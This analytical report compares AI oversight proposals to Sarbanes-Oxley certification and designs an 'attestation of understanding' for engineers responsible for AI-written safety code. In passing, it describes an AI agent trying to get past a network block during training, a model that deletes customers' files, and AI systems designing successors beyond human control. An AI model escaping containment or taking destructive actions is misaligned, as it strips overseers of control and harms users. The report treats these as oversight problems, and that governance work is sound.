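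A year after Doutt spoke, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said that AI was changing too quickly for prescriptive rules. Ho (2026), in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, reports that Dusza's office might publish reminders instead. Dusza asked whether managers knew which AI systems their outside service providers used, and "how much do we understand" about the AI spreading through companies' own reporting processes.

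Officers may not know that some of this AI exists. The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) warns of "invisible AI," which vendors build into ordinary accounting software, and "shadow AI," which employees use outside approved channels. The two officers state in paragraph 4 of the Section 302 certificate that they designed the controls or supervised their design. If a software update has quietly replaced a fixed rule with a model, they may be making that statement about a control they have never examined. Few companies are likely to learn of this through sub-certification, since hardly any of those EY surveyed asked signers about AI.

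## What AI developers' leaders are already asked to commit to

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Each company promised four layers of controls and audits for its most capable models. These layers closely resemble the Sarbanes-Oxley system, but the Accord has no equivalent of the Section 302 certificate.

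### The Accord's four layers

The first two columns below pair each layer with its nearest counterpart for company accounts. The layers appear as quoted in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

| What each company promises | Nearest counterpart | What the Accord leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use | Internal control over financial reporting | A recognized framework, such as COSO, for judging the controls |
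| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Management's testing for the Section 404 report | A published conclusion |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls | The auditor attestation | An auditing standard, a supervisor and a published opinion |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports and oversees repairs | The audit committee | A stated power to hire and pay the auditor |

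*Alignment* here means roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models out of computer systems they aren't supposed to enter.

Suppose a laboratory blocks its AI agents from reaching the internet during training. The block and its alarm belong to the first layer. The internal team tries to get an agent past the block, and the outside evaluator examines the team's results or repeats the test. The directors on the committee learn that the block failed twice in May and ask what has changed since. All four layers could work perfectly even if no one at the laboratory could explain why the agent tried to get out.

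None of the layers mentions whether staff understand the models or the code AI has written. This omission may become more serious over time. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all the leading developers, said of the models, "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing" (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

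The outside evaluator checks whether the controls are "operating as intended," and the company decides what it intended. A company could therefore set itself a low standard, meet it and receive a favorable report. A financial auditor must also decide whether the controls are well designed, and judges them against a framework written by a third party.

The Accord also sets no qualifications or independence rules for evaluators, prescribes no testing method, and doesn't require companies to publish the results, as the National Law Review points out. In these respects it is weaker than the audit system that failed at Enron. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, needed a state license, worked to professional standards, and published its opinion on the company's accounts.

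The board committee only has to be independent. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act goes a little further for audit committees: a company must disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if it doesn't, explain why. Under the SEC's definition, the expert has to understand accounting principles, financial statements and internal controls. Few other rules under the Act deal with what a person understands. But the definition covers general knowledge, so a director could meet it without knowing how the pump maker decides when to record a sale.

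### A signed promise

The Accord carries personal signatures, but news reports disagree about who signed for OpenAI. AP lists Sam Altman, the chief executive, while ANI lists Greg Brockman, the president. The difference has no legal consequence because no rule determines who has to sign. Section 302 specifies which two officers must sign, and nobody can sign for them.

More importantly, a Section 302 certificate mostly describes the past and present, so it can be false on the day the officer signs it, whereas the executives who signed the Accord made a promise about the future. If one of their companies never appoints an evaluator, it will have broken the promise, but its executive won't have certified anything false. The assurances that TSB's board received before the bank's failed migration had a similar weakness, because they were largely statements of good intentions. The Accord's executives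 also signed only once, while a company's two officers sign a Section 302 certificate every quarter.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding." It creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to check compliance. But the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public commitment. The FTC was already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the federal task force that is considering how existing liability law applies to AI developers.

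Such a case would probably be easier to bring over the promise to use an outside evaluator than over the promise of "robust" controls, because whether a company used an evaluator is a plain question of fact. In the SolarWinds case, a judge dismissed claims about vague praise of the company's security but let a claim about a specific statement proceed. That was a securities case, so it is only a loose guide to what the FTC could prove.

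### Deadlines for the end of the year

Officials met representatives of the companies on 3 December 2026 and set the first deadlines, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies were to have minimum internal standards for those controls and would "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

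This order looks backwards to an accountant. At a listed company the audit committee hires the auditor, but under the December timetable a laboratory could hire its auditor a month before the board committee's target date for meeting. The auditor might also start before the company has standards to audit against. This could be practical, since an experienced evaluator might help to write good standards, but the evaluator would then be judging controls it had helped to design.

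The statement also leaves open whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own. Readers could compare the results only if the standards were similar and the companies published something, which they haven't promised to do.

Anthropic and OpenAI made an overlapping pledge abroad when they signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, agreeing to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the US government did not sign, and that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

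### Who signs under state law

SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, came close to becoming law in 2024. It at first required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so a knowingly false certificate would have been a crime. That August its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, replaced this with a yearly statement of compliance backed by civil penalties. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive would have signed the statement and sent it to the state's attorney general.

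The statement had to assess what serious harm the model could cause and how likely the developer's safety procedures were to fail to prevent it. The developer also had to describe how the signer had verified compliance, including what the signer had read, the tests behind the statement and any outside parties the company had relied on. The Section 302 certificate includes none of this. An executive who had read only a two-page summary would have had to admit it or lie. In the Jensen case, by contrast, the court left open how much an officer must check before signing.

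But the statement did not have to cover whether the developer's staff understood the model. An executive could have listed a hundred tests and signed truthfully even if the engineers had no idea why the model passed them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because he thought regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Because the bill never became law, nobody knows whether having to describe their own checks would have made executives check more.

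A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, also by Wiener. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The company makes these statements, and no executive has to certify them personally. If the company makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

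New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law in most respects. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The department already collects yearly cybersecurity certificates from banks and insurers, so it has seen how a signed certificate can go wrong. The AI law doesn't appear to require a certificate, however, and it places its main duties on the company.

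Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits starting in 2028. The audits resemble Sarbanes-Oxley's auditor attestation more than its executive certification, because they rely on someone else's examination rather than the leader's word.

The state laws mostly rely on published documents. An outsider can compare a developer's framework with what the developer later does, which is harder with a short certificate in standard wording. But a developer can accurately write in its framework that trained staff review every AI-written change, and the framework still won't show what those staff understood.

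### Developers whose shares trade on the stock market

Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, so their chief executives and finance chiefs already sign Section 302 and Section 906 certifications. The leaders of a private laboratory sign neither, although the general ban on securities fraud also covers shares that the laboratory sells to private investors.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both considered selling shares to the public. If a company does, its chief executive and finance chief must certify its quarterly and annual reports, starting with the first. They don't certify the offering, but they do sign its registration statement, and the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue them if that statement contains a material error. They can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what they signed. So an officer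 who didn't investigate is in a worse position than one who did, whereas the words "based on my knowledge" in the Section 302 certificate seem, at first reading, to favor the officer who didn't.

Under current rules, a newly listed company doesn't have to include management's assessment of its financial controls until its second annual report. A laboratory with billions of dollars in revenue would also need an auditor's attestation at that point, because it would be too large for the emerging growth company exemption. Under the SEC's May 2026 proposal, it could wait about five years before needing the attestation.

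None of this would require a laboratory's leader to say that anyone understands its models. The certificate could still cover a gap in understanding if it mattered to investors. Suppose most of a laboratory's revenue comes from a model that occasionally deletes customers' files, and no engineer can explain why. A reasonable investor would probably want to know. Disclosure controls are supposed to bring such problems to the officers' attention, and if the annual report left this one out, the officers might be unable to certify, as paragraph 2 requires, that the report has no misleading omissions.

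This is an inference from the general rules, and it has a limit, because the test is whether something matters to investors. A gap in an internal research system that earns no money might be dangerous but not material, at least until there was an accident. The SolarWinds ruling also suggests that the rules on accounting controls wouldn't cover such a gap.

A cybersecurity rule that the SEC adopted in 2023 comes somewhat closer to addressing competence. It requires listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, which managers are responsible, and what relevant expertise those managers have. Under a similar rule for AI-built systems, investors would learn about the responsible manager's qualifications and experience, but not whether that manager could explain code that an AI had recently written.

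### The case for a Sarbanes-Oxley Act for AI

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a preprint posted in February 2026, proposes to copy the Act's main parts: personal certification, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls. It argues that AI developers report on their own systems' capabilities, safety tests and readiness for release, while outsiders know much less and nobody is personally liable for a misrepresentation. It also proposes two rules with no counterpart in finance. Developers would have to disclose features that make a system seem human, and they could not escape blame by treating the AI as a legal person.

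The preprint hasn't been through a journal's review, and it overstates the parallel with 2002 by listing the lack of compulsory outside verification as a shared cause. Public companies already needed audits then, and Arthur Andersen audited Enron. Congress acted because that outside check had failed, and it created the PCAOB in response. This strengthens the case for an oversight body but weakens any hope that compulsory audits would be enough.

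Personal certification would probably add most where the leader already has access to the facts. A chief executive certifying that a published safety test is accurate can check by asking for the results. The proposal covers claims about capabilities and readiness, which can be retested much as claims about revenue can, but not claims about whether staff understand a system.

### Licensed verifiers

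Some members of Congress want the government to license the auditors instead. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the other sponsors (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). The bill predates the Accord by two months and so doesn't codify it, but it would supply several things the Accord lacks.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts more duties on larger developers. According to PolicyRisk, a "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI in the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. According to BillTrack50's summary, large developers would publish a risk framework and undergo yearly independent audits of whether they follow it. Licensed verification organizations would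 also continually examine very large developers and judge whether their frameworks are good enough to control catastrophic risks.

The Accord avoids that second question. A company can follow a poor plan faithfully and still pass an audit that checks only compliance.

A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) puts the civil penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that published a required report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. That is only 0.6 percent of the $5 billion in revenue that helps define a very large developer, and a company might accept the penalty to keep something secret. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which a company could not treat as a routine expense.

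Supporters expect competition to keep the verifiers honest. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, likes that the bill sets one public standard, lets verifiers improve their methods, and allows the government to revoke the license of any whose work proves unreliable. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that each verifier would build a track record, and that no developer wants to work with one known to be slow or incompetent.

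The second argument is only partly right. A developer wants a fast and competent verifier, but it may not want a strict one. If two firms are equally quick and one finds twice as many problems, the developer has a reason to hire the other. Andersen had a fine reputation for decades, and Enron wanted Andersen's name on its accounts. The quality of the system would therefore depend mainly on whether the Department of Commerce noticed bad work and was willing to revoke licenses.

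OpenAI supports requiring independent audits of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review each covered developer, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. This duty is useful because it would keep an evaluator from staying quiet to satisfy its client. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation, which would benefit a company that operates in every state.

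There is less agreement about who should supervise. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the laboratories and backed by the government, with a majority of independent directors. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates stockbrokers. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The PCAOB, a private body that answers to the SEC, is somewhere between the two.

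Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. AP reported that there was no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, or on whether that law should override state rules. Democrats were about to take control of Congress, and Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, had won a seat in the House.

### Who chooses the auditor

The sharpest disagreement over the Accord is about whether each company should pick its own evaluator. The Cato Institute defends this because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. Cato also argues that an audit could later help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. A license restricts who may do the work, and in a field this young the best evaluators may be small research groups that would struggle with the paperwork.

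Critics reply that an evaluator chosen by the company has an incentive to please it. The National Law Review accepts that such an evaluator can do useful work, but says its credibility depends on safeguards that the Accord doesn't contain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from a rule that shut out less formal competitors.

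Experience with financial auditing supports the critics on the conflict of interest but offers no simple fix. More than two decades after Enron, listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, though the PCAOB now supervises those auditors. By that precedent, letting companies choose their auditors is tolerable when somebody else inspects the auditors' work, but nobody inspects the work of the Accord's evaluators.

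Representative Josh Gottheimer accepts that outside testers are useful to developers, but he argues that the government still has to do its own reviews because the testers don't have enough capacity or the necessary security clearances. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 with the Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30 (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Developers would not be paying their reviewer as a client, but the reviews would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and chemical, biological or radiological weapons, not for gaps in what the developer's engineers know.

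A laboratory's own team would be better placed to find those gaps because it can read the code, watch the engineers at work and come back the following week, while an outsider sees only what the company provides. The internal team also risks more by reporting bad news, which is why accountants want internal auditors to report to the board as well as to the managers they examine. The Accord puts the internal team under the board committee's oversight but doesn't say who appoints the team or who can dismiss it.

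Auditors also depend on records. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but says oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. A tester can examine the pump maker's saved shipping comparisons months later. But if an engineer approves an AI-written change in March and nobody records what he knew about it, an auditor in November can ask him to explain the code without being able to tell whether he understood it when he approved it.

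## How an attestation of understanding could work, and where it would fail

The simplest attestation would have each engineer sign a form confirming that they understand the code they are responsible for. The laboratory's leader would then sign based on those forms, much as chief executives already rely on sub-certifications. This could fail because an engineer can sincerely believe they understand code that they don't.

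### How people misjudge their own understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then to write step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found that experts also overestimate their understanding.

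One possible reason, which *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. An engineer who runs a filter for private data every day knows which settings to use, and may mistake this for knowing how the filter decides what is private. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another reason, that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. If so, an engineer whose AI assistant will explain any line on request may feel he knows code he has never read.

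### How well developers understand code written with AI

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested developers directly. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chatbot. For a third task, participants only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in all three pieces of code and unexpectedly asked the participants to find them.

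| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5 percent | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80 percent | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9 percent | 87.2 seconds |

So people understood code they had written with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but considerably better than a stranger's code. When asked to rate their understanding, 18 of 33 participants gave both of their own programs the same score. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since people who rated themselves one point higher took about 20 percent less time to find each error.

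The gap was larger when the AI edited the code itself. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a browser game, either with an agent that changed their files or with a chatbot that offered only generic snippets. The agent's users built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on twelve questions about their own code. When both groups had to extend their games without the agent, the students who had used it did only about as well as the others, despite starting from better code. The agent's users did report understanding less, and the self-ratings correlated with the scores.

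In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors, and was not significantly faster. Participants who left the writing or debugging to the AI averaged less than 40 percent on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations averaged 65 percent or more. But each pattern of use had only two to seven people, and the more curious participants may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

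Working code was poor evidence of understanding in two small studies. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar program of about 3,800 lines. They did better at this with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but their comprehension scores didn't improve significantly. *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) studied ten experienced developers. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain their solution, while another passed few but explained theirs well.

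The most encouraging result for an attestation is from an experiment with 78 novice programmers, reported in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026). Some could use AI freely, while others had to explain each substantial piece of AI-written code before they could accept it. Both groups built programs that worked about equally well. They then had 30 minutes to repair a program without AI, and 77 percent of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39 percent of the group that had to explain the code. Having to explain code may therefore give people some of the understanding that the explanation is meant to test.

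None of these experiments took place at an AI laboratory. Most participants were students or novices, the programs were small, and most of the AI models dated from 2024 or 2025. A laboratory's engineers are more skilled, but they supervise systems too large for anyone to read in full, so their comprehension could be better or worse than these figures suggest.

### Which systems, and whose understanding

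No law or standard defines an attestation of understanding, so the design that follows is this report's own. Some parts come from financial certification and others from these experiments.

The laboratory would start a register of the AI-built systems whose failure could cause serious harm. These might include the block that keeps AI agents off the internet during training, the filter that removes private data, and the program that scores safety tests. Staff would divide each system into components small enough for one person to explain, and the register would name one person responsible for each component. The leader would attest to what those people understand, without claiming to understand the code herself.

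Important connections between components would need their own entries. Otherwise, every component could have an engineer who understood it while nobody could say what happens when the filter and the scoring program disagree. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) cites the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that programmers build a theory of a system by working on it, and argues that they weaken this theory when they accept changes without working out how each one fits in.

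AI models are the hardest systems to include. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* calls the most advanced ones "black boxes" that developers grow more than they build. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading laboratory now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. If models had to meet the same standard as ordinary code, an honest leader would have to acknowledge a gap for every model. It would be more useful for the certificate to list models separately and state only that staff have tested their behavior on specified kinds of tasks and can shut them down, without describing this as understanding.

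### A testable meaning of "understand"

Nobody understands anything completely. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, makes this point about scientific explanations, which he considers always incomplete. A certificate therefore has to state how much understanding is enough, and for what. Oertel's team judged comprehension relative to the task a developer has to perform, and a laboratory could do the same. For the network block, the examination might look like this:

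| The engineer must | Test | AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Describe how the current code decides which connections to refuse, and why | Barred |
| Predict | Say what the block will do in ten new situations, which the examiner then runs | Barred |
| Change | Find and repair a planted error without breaking anything else | Allowed, from a different model than the one that wrote the code |
| Stop | Shut down a test copy of the training run within five minutes | Barred |

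Researchers have already tried versions of most of these tests. Sankaranarayanan graded explanations from 1 to 5. Restating the code earned a 1, and passing required at least a 3, which meant explaining how the parts interact and why the code works. An AI model did the grading, and a laboratory might not want to rely on that. *Beyond the Prompt* compared each explanation with the code the developer had submitted, because a good general account of how such a feature should work may not describe that code.

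*Faster but Not Wiser* tested prediction by asking students how a program would behave if someone removed a certain block of code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) left the code visible during its quiz but allowed only two to three minutes, so that participants couldn't put off reading it until then. An examiner could also limit the time, so that an engineer couldn't wait until the test to read the network block for the first time.

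There is a case for allowing AI help, since engineers will have it in their daily work. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment in which programmers answered 90.2 percent of comprehension questions correctly with a tool that attaches short explanations to newly generated code, compared with 65 percent with an ordinary chatbot. But the AI may be unavailable in an emergency, or may itself be what has gone wrong, so an engineer should be able to explain and stop a safety-relevant component without it.

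A ban would need enforcing. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 percent of participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway. In the next, about 25 percent still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem only after moving to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

### When a gap is material

If an engineer fails the examination and nobody else responsible for the component can pass it, the laboratory has found a comprehension gap. Many gaps won't matter much, for example if nobody can explain the code that picks colors for an internal chart.

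The accounting definition of a material weakness suggests a threshold for gaps in comprehension. A gap would be material if it left a reasonable possibility that staff would fail to foresee, notice or stop a serious harm in time. A gap in their understanding of the network block would count even if the block had never failed. The laboratory would have to define "serious harm" beforehand, for example as an agent's unauthorized access to an outside system or the exposure of more than 1,000 people's private data.

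Small gaps can add up, so the laboratory would also have to judge them together. But a gap might not be material if staff understand a second, simpler block that would stop the same agent.

This leaves room for judgment, and company managers tended to rate control problems as less severe than their auditors did. An outside examiner should therefore have the final say on whether a gap is material.

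### Evidence and the outside check

For each examination, the laboratory would keep the questions, the answers, the grade, the date, the version of the code and a note of any AI help. A later reviewer could then see what the engineer knew when he took responsibility for the component, and could regrade his answers.

A pass should expire after perhaps six months, or sooner if the component changes substantially, because people forget. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 48 percent of the students who had used AI could accurately recall a line of their own code right after the session, compared with 85 percent of those who had not. In a later test, 41 percent of the AI users couldn't recall any line, up from 24 percent, while the figure for the others stayed at 4 percent. Recalling a line is a narrow skill, and an engineer can look up the code, but the result is still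 a reason to set an expiry date.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. An outside examiner would help only if the laboratory didn't control the test. The examiner should pick the components at random, announce them a day or two ahead and write at least some of the questions. Some engineers would cram, but that isn't much of a problem, since an engineer who crams successfully has learned how the component works, at least for a while. The evaluators that companies appoint under the White House Accord could do this work, although the Accord doesn't require it.

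### A model certificate

A short certificate might read:

> *Attestation of understanding for the quarter ending [date]*
>
> 1. The attached register lists the laboratory's safety-relevant AI-built systems, their components and the person responsible for each component.
> 2. In this attestation, a person "understands" a component if they have passed the attached examination on its current version within the past six months.
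> 3. [Examiner] tested the people responsible for all [number] components marked critical, and [number] of those people passed. [Examiner] also tested the people responsible for [number] other components chosen at random, and [number] of those people passed.
> 4. I have read the examiner's report and questioned the people who failed.
> 5. *Sign one:* (a) After these steps, I know of no material comprehension gap. (b) I acknowledge the material comprehension gaps listed in the annex, which gives the temporary safeguard for each and the date by which the laboratory will close it.
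> 6. This attestation does not mean that the systems are safe or free of errors.

The choice in paragraph 5 follows New York's cybersecurity rule, which lets a company either certify compliance or acknowledge its failures. Paragraphs 3 and 4 address the problem with the knowledge qualifier, which is that a leader could avoid the facts and then attest, "I know of no material comprehension gap." She can't sign those two paragraphs if she has asked no questions. Paragraph 6 is included because staff can understand a component that doesn't work.

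### An invented example with 600 components

Suppose a laboratory has 600 safety-relevant components. This example leaves out the critical list to keep the arithmetic simple. The outside examiner draws 30 components at random, and the responsible person passes the examination for 24 of them. The best estimate is that staff understand 80 percent of the 600 components, which leaves about 120 that they don't.

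Thirty is a small sample, so the true share could be some way off. The Wilson method, a standard formula for this problem, gives a 95 percent interval. If the examiner repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share. With a pass rate *p* of 0.8, a sample size *n* of 30 and a *z* of 1.96, which is the value for 95 percent, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.864 ± 0.157) ÷ 1.128,

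or about 63 and 90 percent. Somewhere between roughly 60 and 220 of the 600 components probably have a responsible person who doesn't understand them. With these results in front of her, the leader could sign some sentences and not others:

| Sentence | Could she truthfully sign it? |
|---|---|
| "Responsible staff understand our safety-relevant components." | No, because six of the 30 failed. |
| "Responsible staff understand at least 80 percent of our safety-relevant components." | No. The true share could easily be 70 percent. |
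| "Of 30 components drawn at random, responsible staff passed on 24." | Yes. |
| "We estimate that staff understand 80 percent of the 600 components, with a 95 percent interval of 63 to 90 percent." | Yes. |
| "I know of no material comprehension gap." | Probably not. Even if none of the six is material alone, about 120 gaps in safety-relevant code are hard to dismiss together. |

Before the examination, she might have signed the first sentence in good faith by adding "based on my knowledge."

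She also can't solve the problem by fixing the six failures. Even if their engineers study for a month and all pass, the examiner still hasn't tested the other 570 components, and the sample suggests that staff don't understand about 114 of them. To say with 95 percent confidence that staff understand at least 95 percent of the components, she would need a new random sample of about 59 with no failures (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

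A random sample is also likely to miss a single dangerous gap. If the only gap that could cause a catastrophe is in the network block, a random draw of 30 components from 600 will miss it 95 percent of the time. The model certificate therefore also has the examiner test every component on a critical list.

The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the test itself is accurate. If a lenient examiner passes everyone who understands a component and 30 percent of those who don't, a pass rate of 80 percent means that only about 71 percent understand it (0.71 + 0.3 × 0.29 ≈ 0.80).

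### Accounting has standards, and understanding has none

An accountant who certifies that revenue was $400 million can cite detailed rules on what counts as revenue. No comparable rules define what counts as understanding a network block, so two laboratories could report the same pass rate after very different examinations.

The best reply is that assessments of financial controls also depend on judgment, even with standards. And graders can agree about explanations when the question is narrow enough. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, two researchers separately graded students' written answers on a four-point scale, and their agreement was 0.95 in one condition and 0.86 in the other (1 is perfect agreement).

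High agreement among graders doesn't prove that they measured the right thing. Still, the reply seems good enough to start with for ordinary code, provided that the laboratory publishes sample questions and an outside body sets the pass mark. The reply is much weaker for AI models, because researchers don't agree on what an adequate explanation of a model's behavior would contain.

### Nothing corresponds to a restatement

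Probably the most serious objection is that false attestations of understanding would be hard to detect. When certified accounts prove wrong, the company restates them, and researchers can check what its officers had signed. But if an engineer falsely claims to understand the network block, the block may go on working for years, and even an accident wouldn't prove that he didn't understand it. Leaders could sign attestations every quarter without anyone discovering how many were false or noticing that the exercise had become routine.

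The best reply is that a regulator could create the missing event by sending an examiner back without notice to retest people who had already passed, and to require the laboratory to publish a correction if too many failed. It might work even better to run a drill in which the examiner plants an error in a copy of the system and sees whether the responsible person can find and repair it, much as participants in Oertel's and Sankaranarayanan's studies had to.

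But retests would find false claims slowly. If the examiner draws 30 of the 600 components each quarter, it has only a 19 percent chance of testing a given false claim within a year (1 − 0.95⁴), and a 46 percent chance within three years. Customers, suppliers, new managers and tax inspectors also stumble on errors in accounts, whereas a false claim to understand would come out mainly when someone hired to look for it found it. A regulator that lost interest or funding would therefore also lose most of its evidence of false claims.

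### Systems change faster than certificates

A certificate is out of date once the code changes. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of several AI companies signed a statement to warn of the risk of AI systems designing their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them.

The share of passes that go out of date depends on how fast AI rewrites the system. In an invented example where AI substantially rewrites 2 percent of the 600 components each week, chosen at random, 23 percent of the passes are out of date after a 13-week quarter (1 − 0.98¹³). If AI rewrites 10 percent a week, 75 percent of the passes are out of date by then.

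The laboratory could examine engineers whenever a component changes instead of once a quarter. If 10 percent of components change each week, that means 60 examinations a week. If each examination takes two hours for both the engineer and the examiner, the total is 240 hours a week, or about six full-time jobs, which a large laboratory could staff. Engineers would need even more time to study the new code beforehand. Oertel's participants took about 15 minutes per task with AI and 25 without it, and a laboratory that insisted on understanding would lose some of that saving.

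If AI rewrites code faster than engineers can study it, the leader would have to acknowledge that the staff's understanding has fallen behind. The attestation could still serve its purpose, since a regulator or board would learn of the problem. But a laboratory under competitive pressure might respond by making the examination easier, or by splitting one substantial change into twenty small ones that don't trigger a retest.

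### Protection for people who disclose gaps

Admitting a gap could count against a laboratory in court, as disclosing weak controls seems to have counted against companies that later restated. A law could reduce this risk by protecting gaps that a laboratory discloses in time. Under such a rule:

- A gap that the laboratory reports within 30 days of finding it, together with a temporary safeguard, could not by itself lead to a penalty or serve as proof of negligence.
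- The laboratory would still be liable for the harm on other evidence, for example that its temporary safeguard was obviously inadequate.
- Concealing a known gap, or skipping the examinations, would carry a heavier penalty than having the gap.
- The protection would end after six months unless the laboratory had closed the gap or the regulator had granted an extension.

The time limit matters because disclosing a problem often doesn't lead to fixing it, and some companies report ineffective controls year after year. Without a limit, a laboratory could list every component as a gap and carry on with immunity indefinitely.

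A regulator's promise would probably not stop private lawsuits, so a legislature would have to write the protection into law. The public version of the certificate should give only the number and severity of the gaps, because a detailed list would help attackers.

Engineers need protection as well. If failing an examination costs an engineer his bonus, he'll avoid responsibility for difficult components, and his colleagues will be reluctant to report that he is struggling. The laboratory could treat a first failure as a reason to give him more time or simpler code. Even so, people dislike admitting to an employer that they don't understand their own work, and no legal rule is likely to change that completely.

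### Explanations that staff cannot check

An engineer with 20 components to learn will probably ask an AI to explain them, and may then repeat a fluent but wrong explanation. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found that coding agents can struggle to understand code. Asking the AI to check its own work may not help much. Among the ten developers in *Beyond the Prompt*, the groups that most often asked the agent for such checks spent the least time testing the program themselves, though the sample was too small to show a general pattern.

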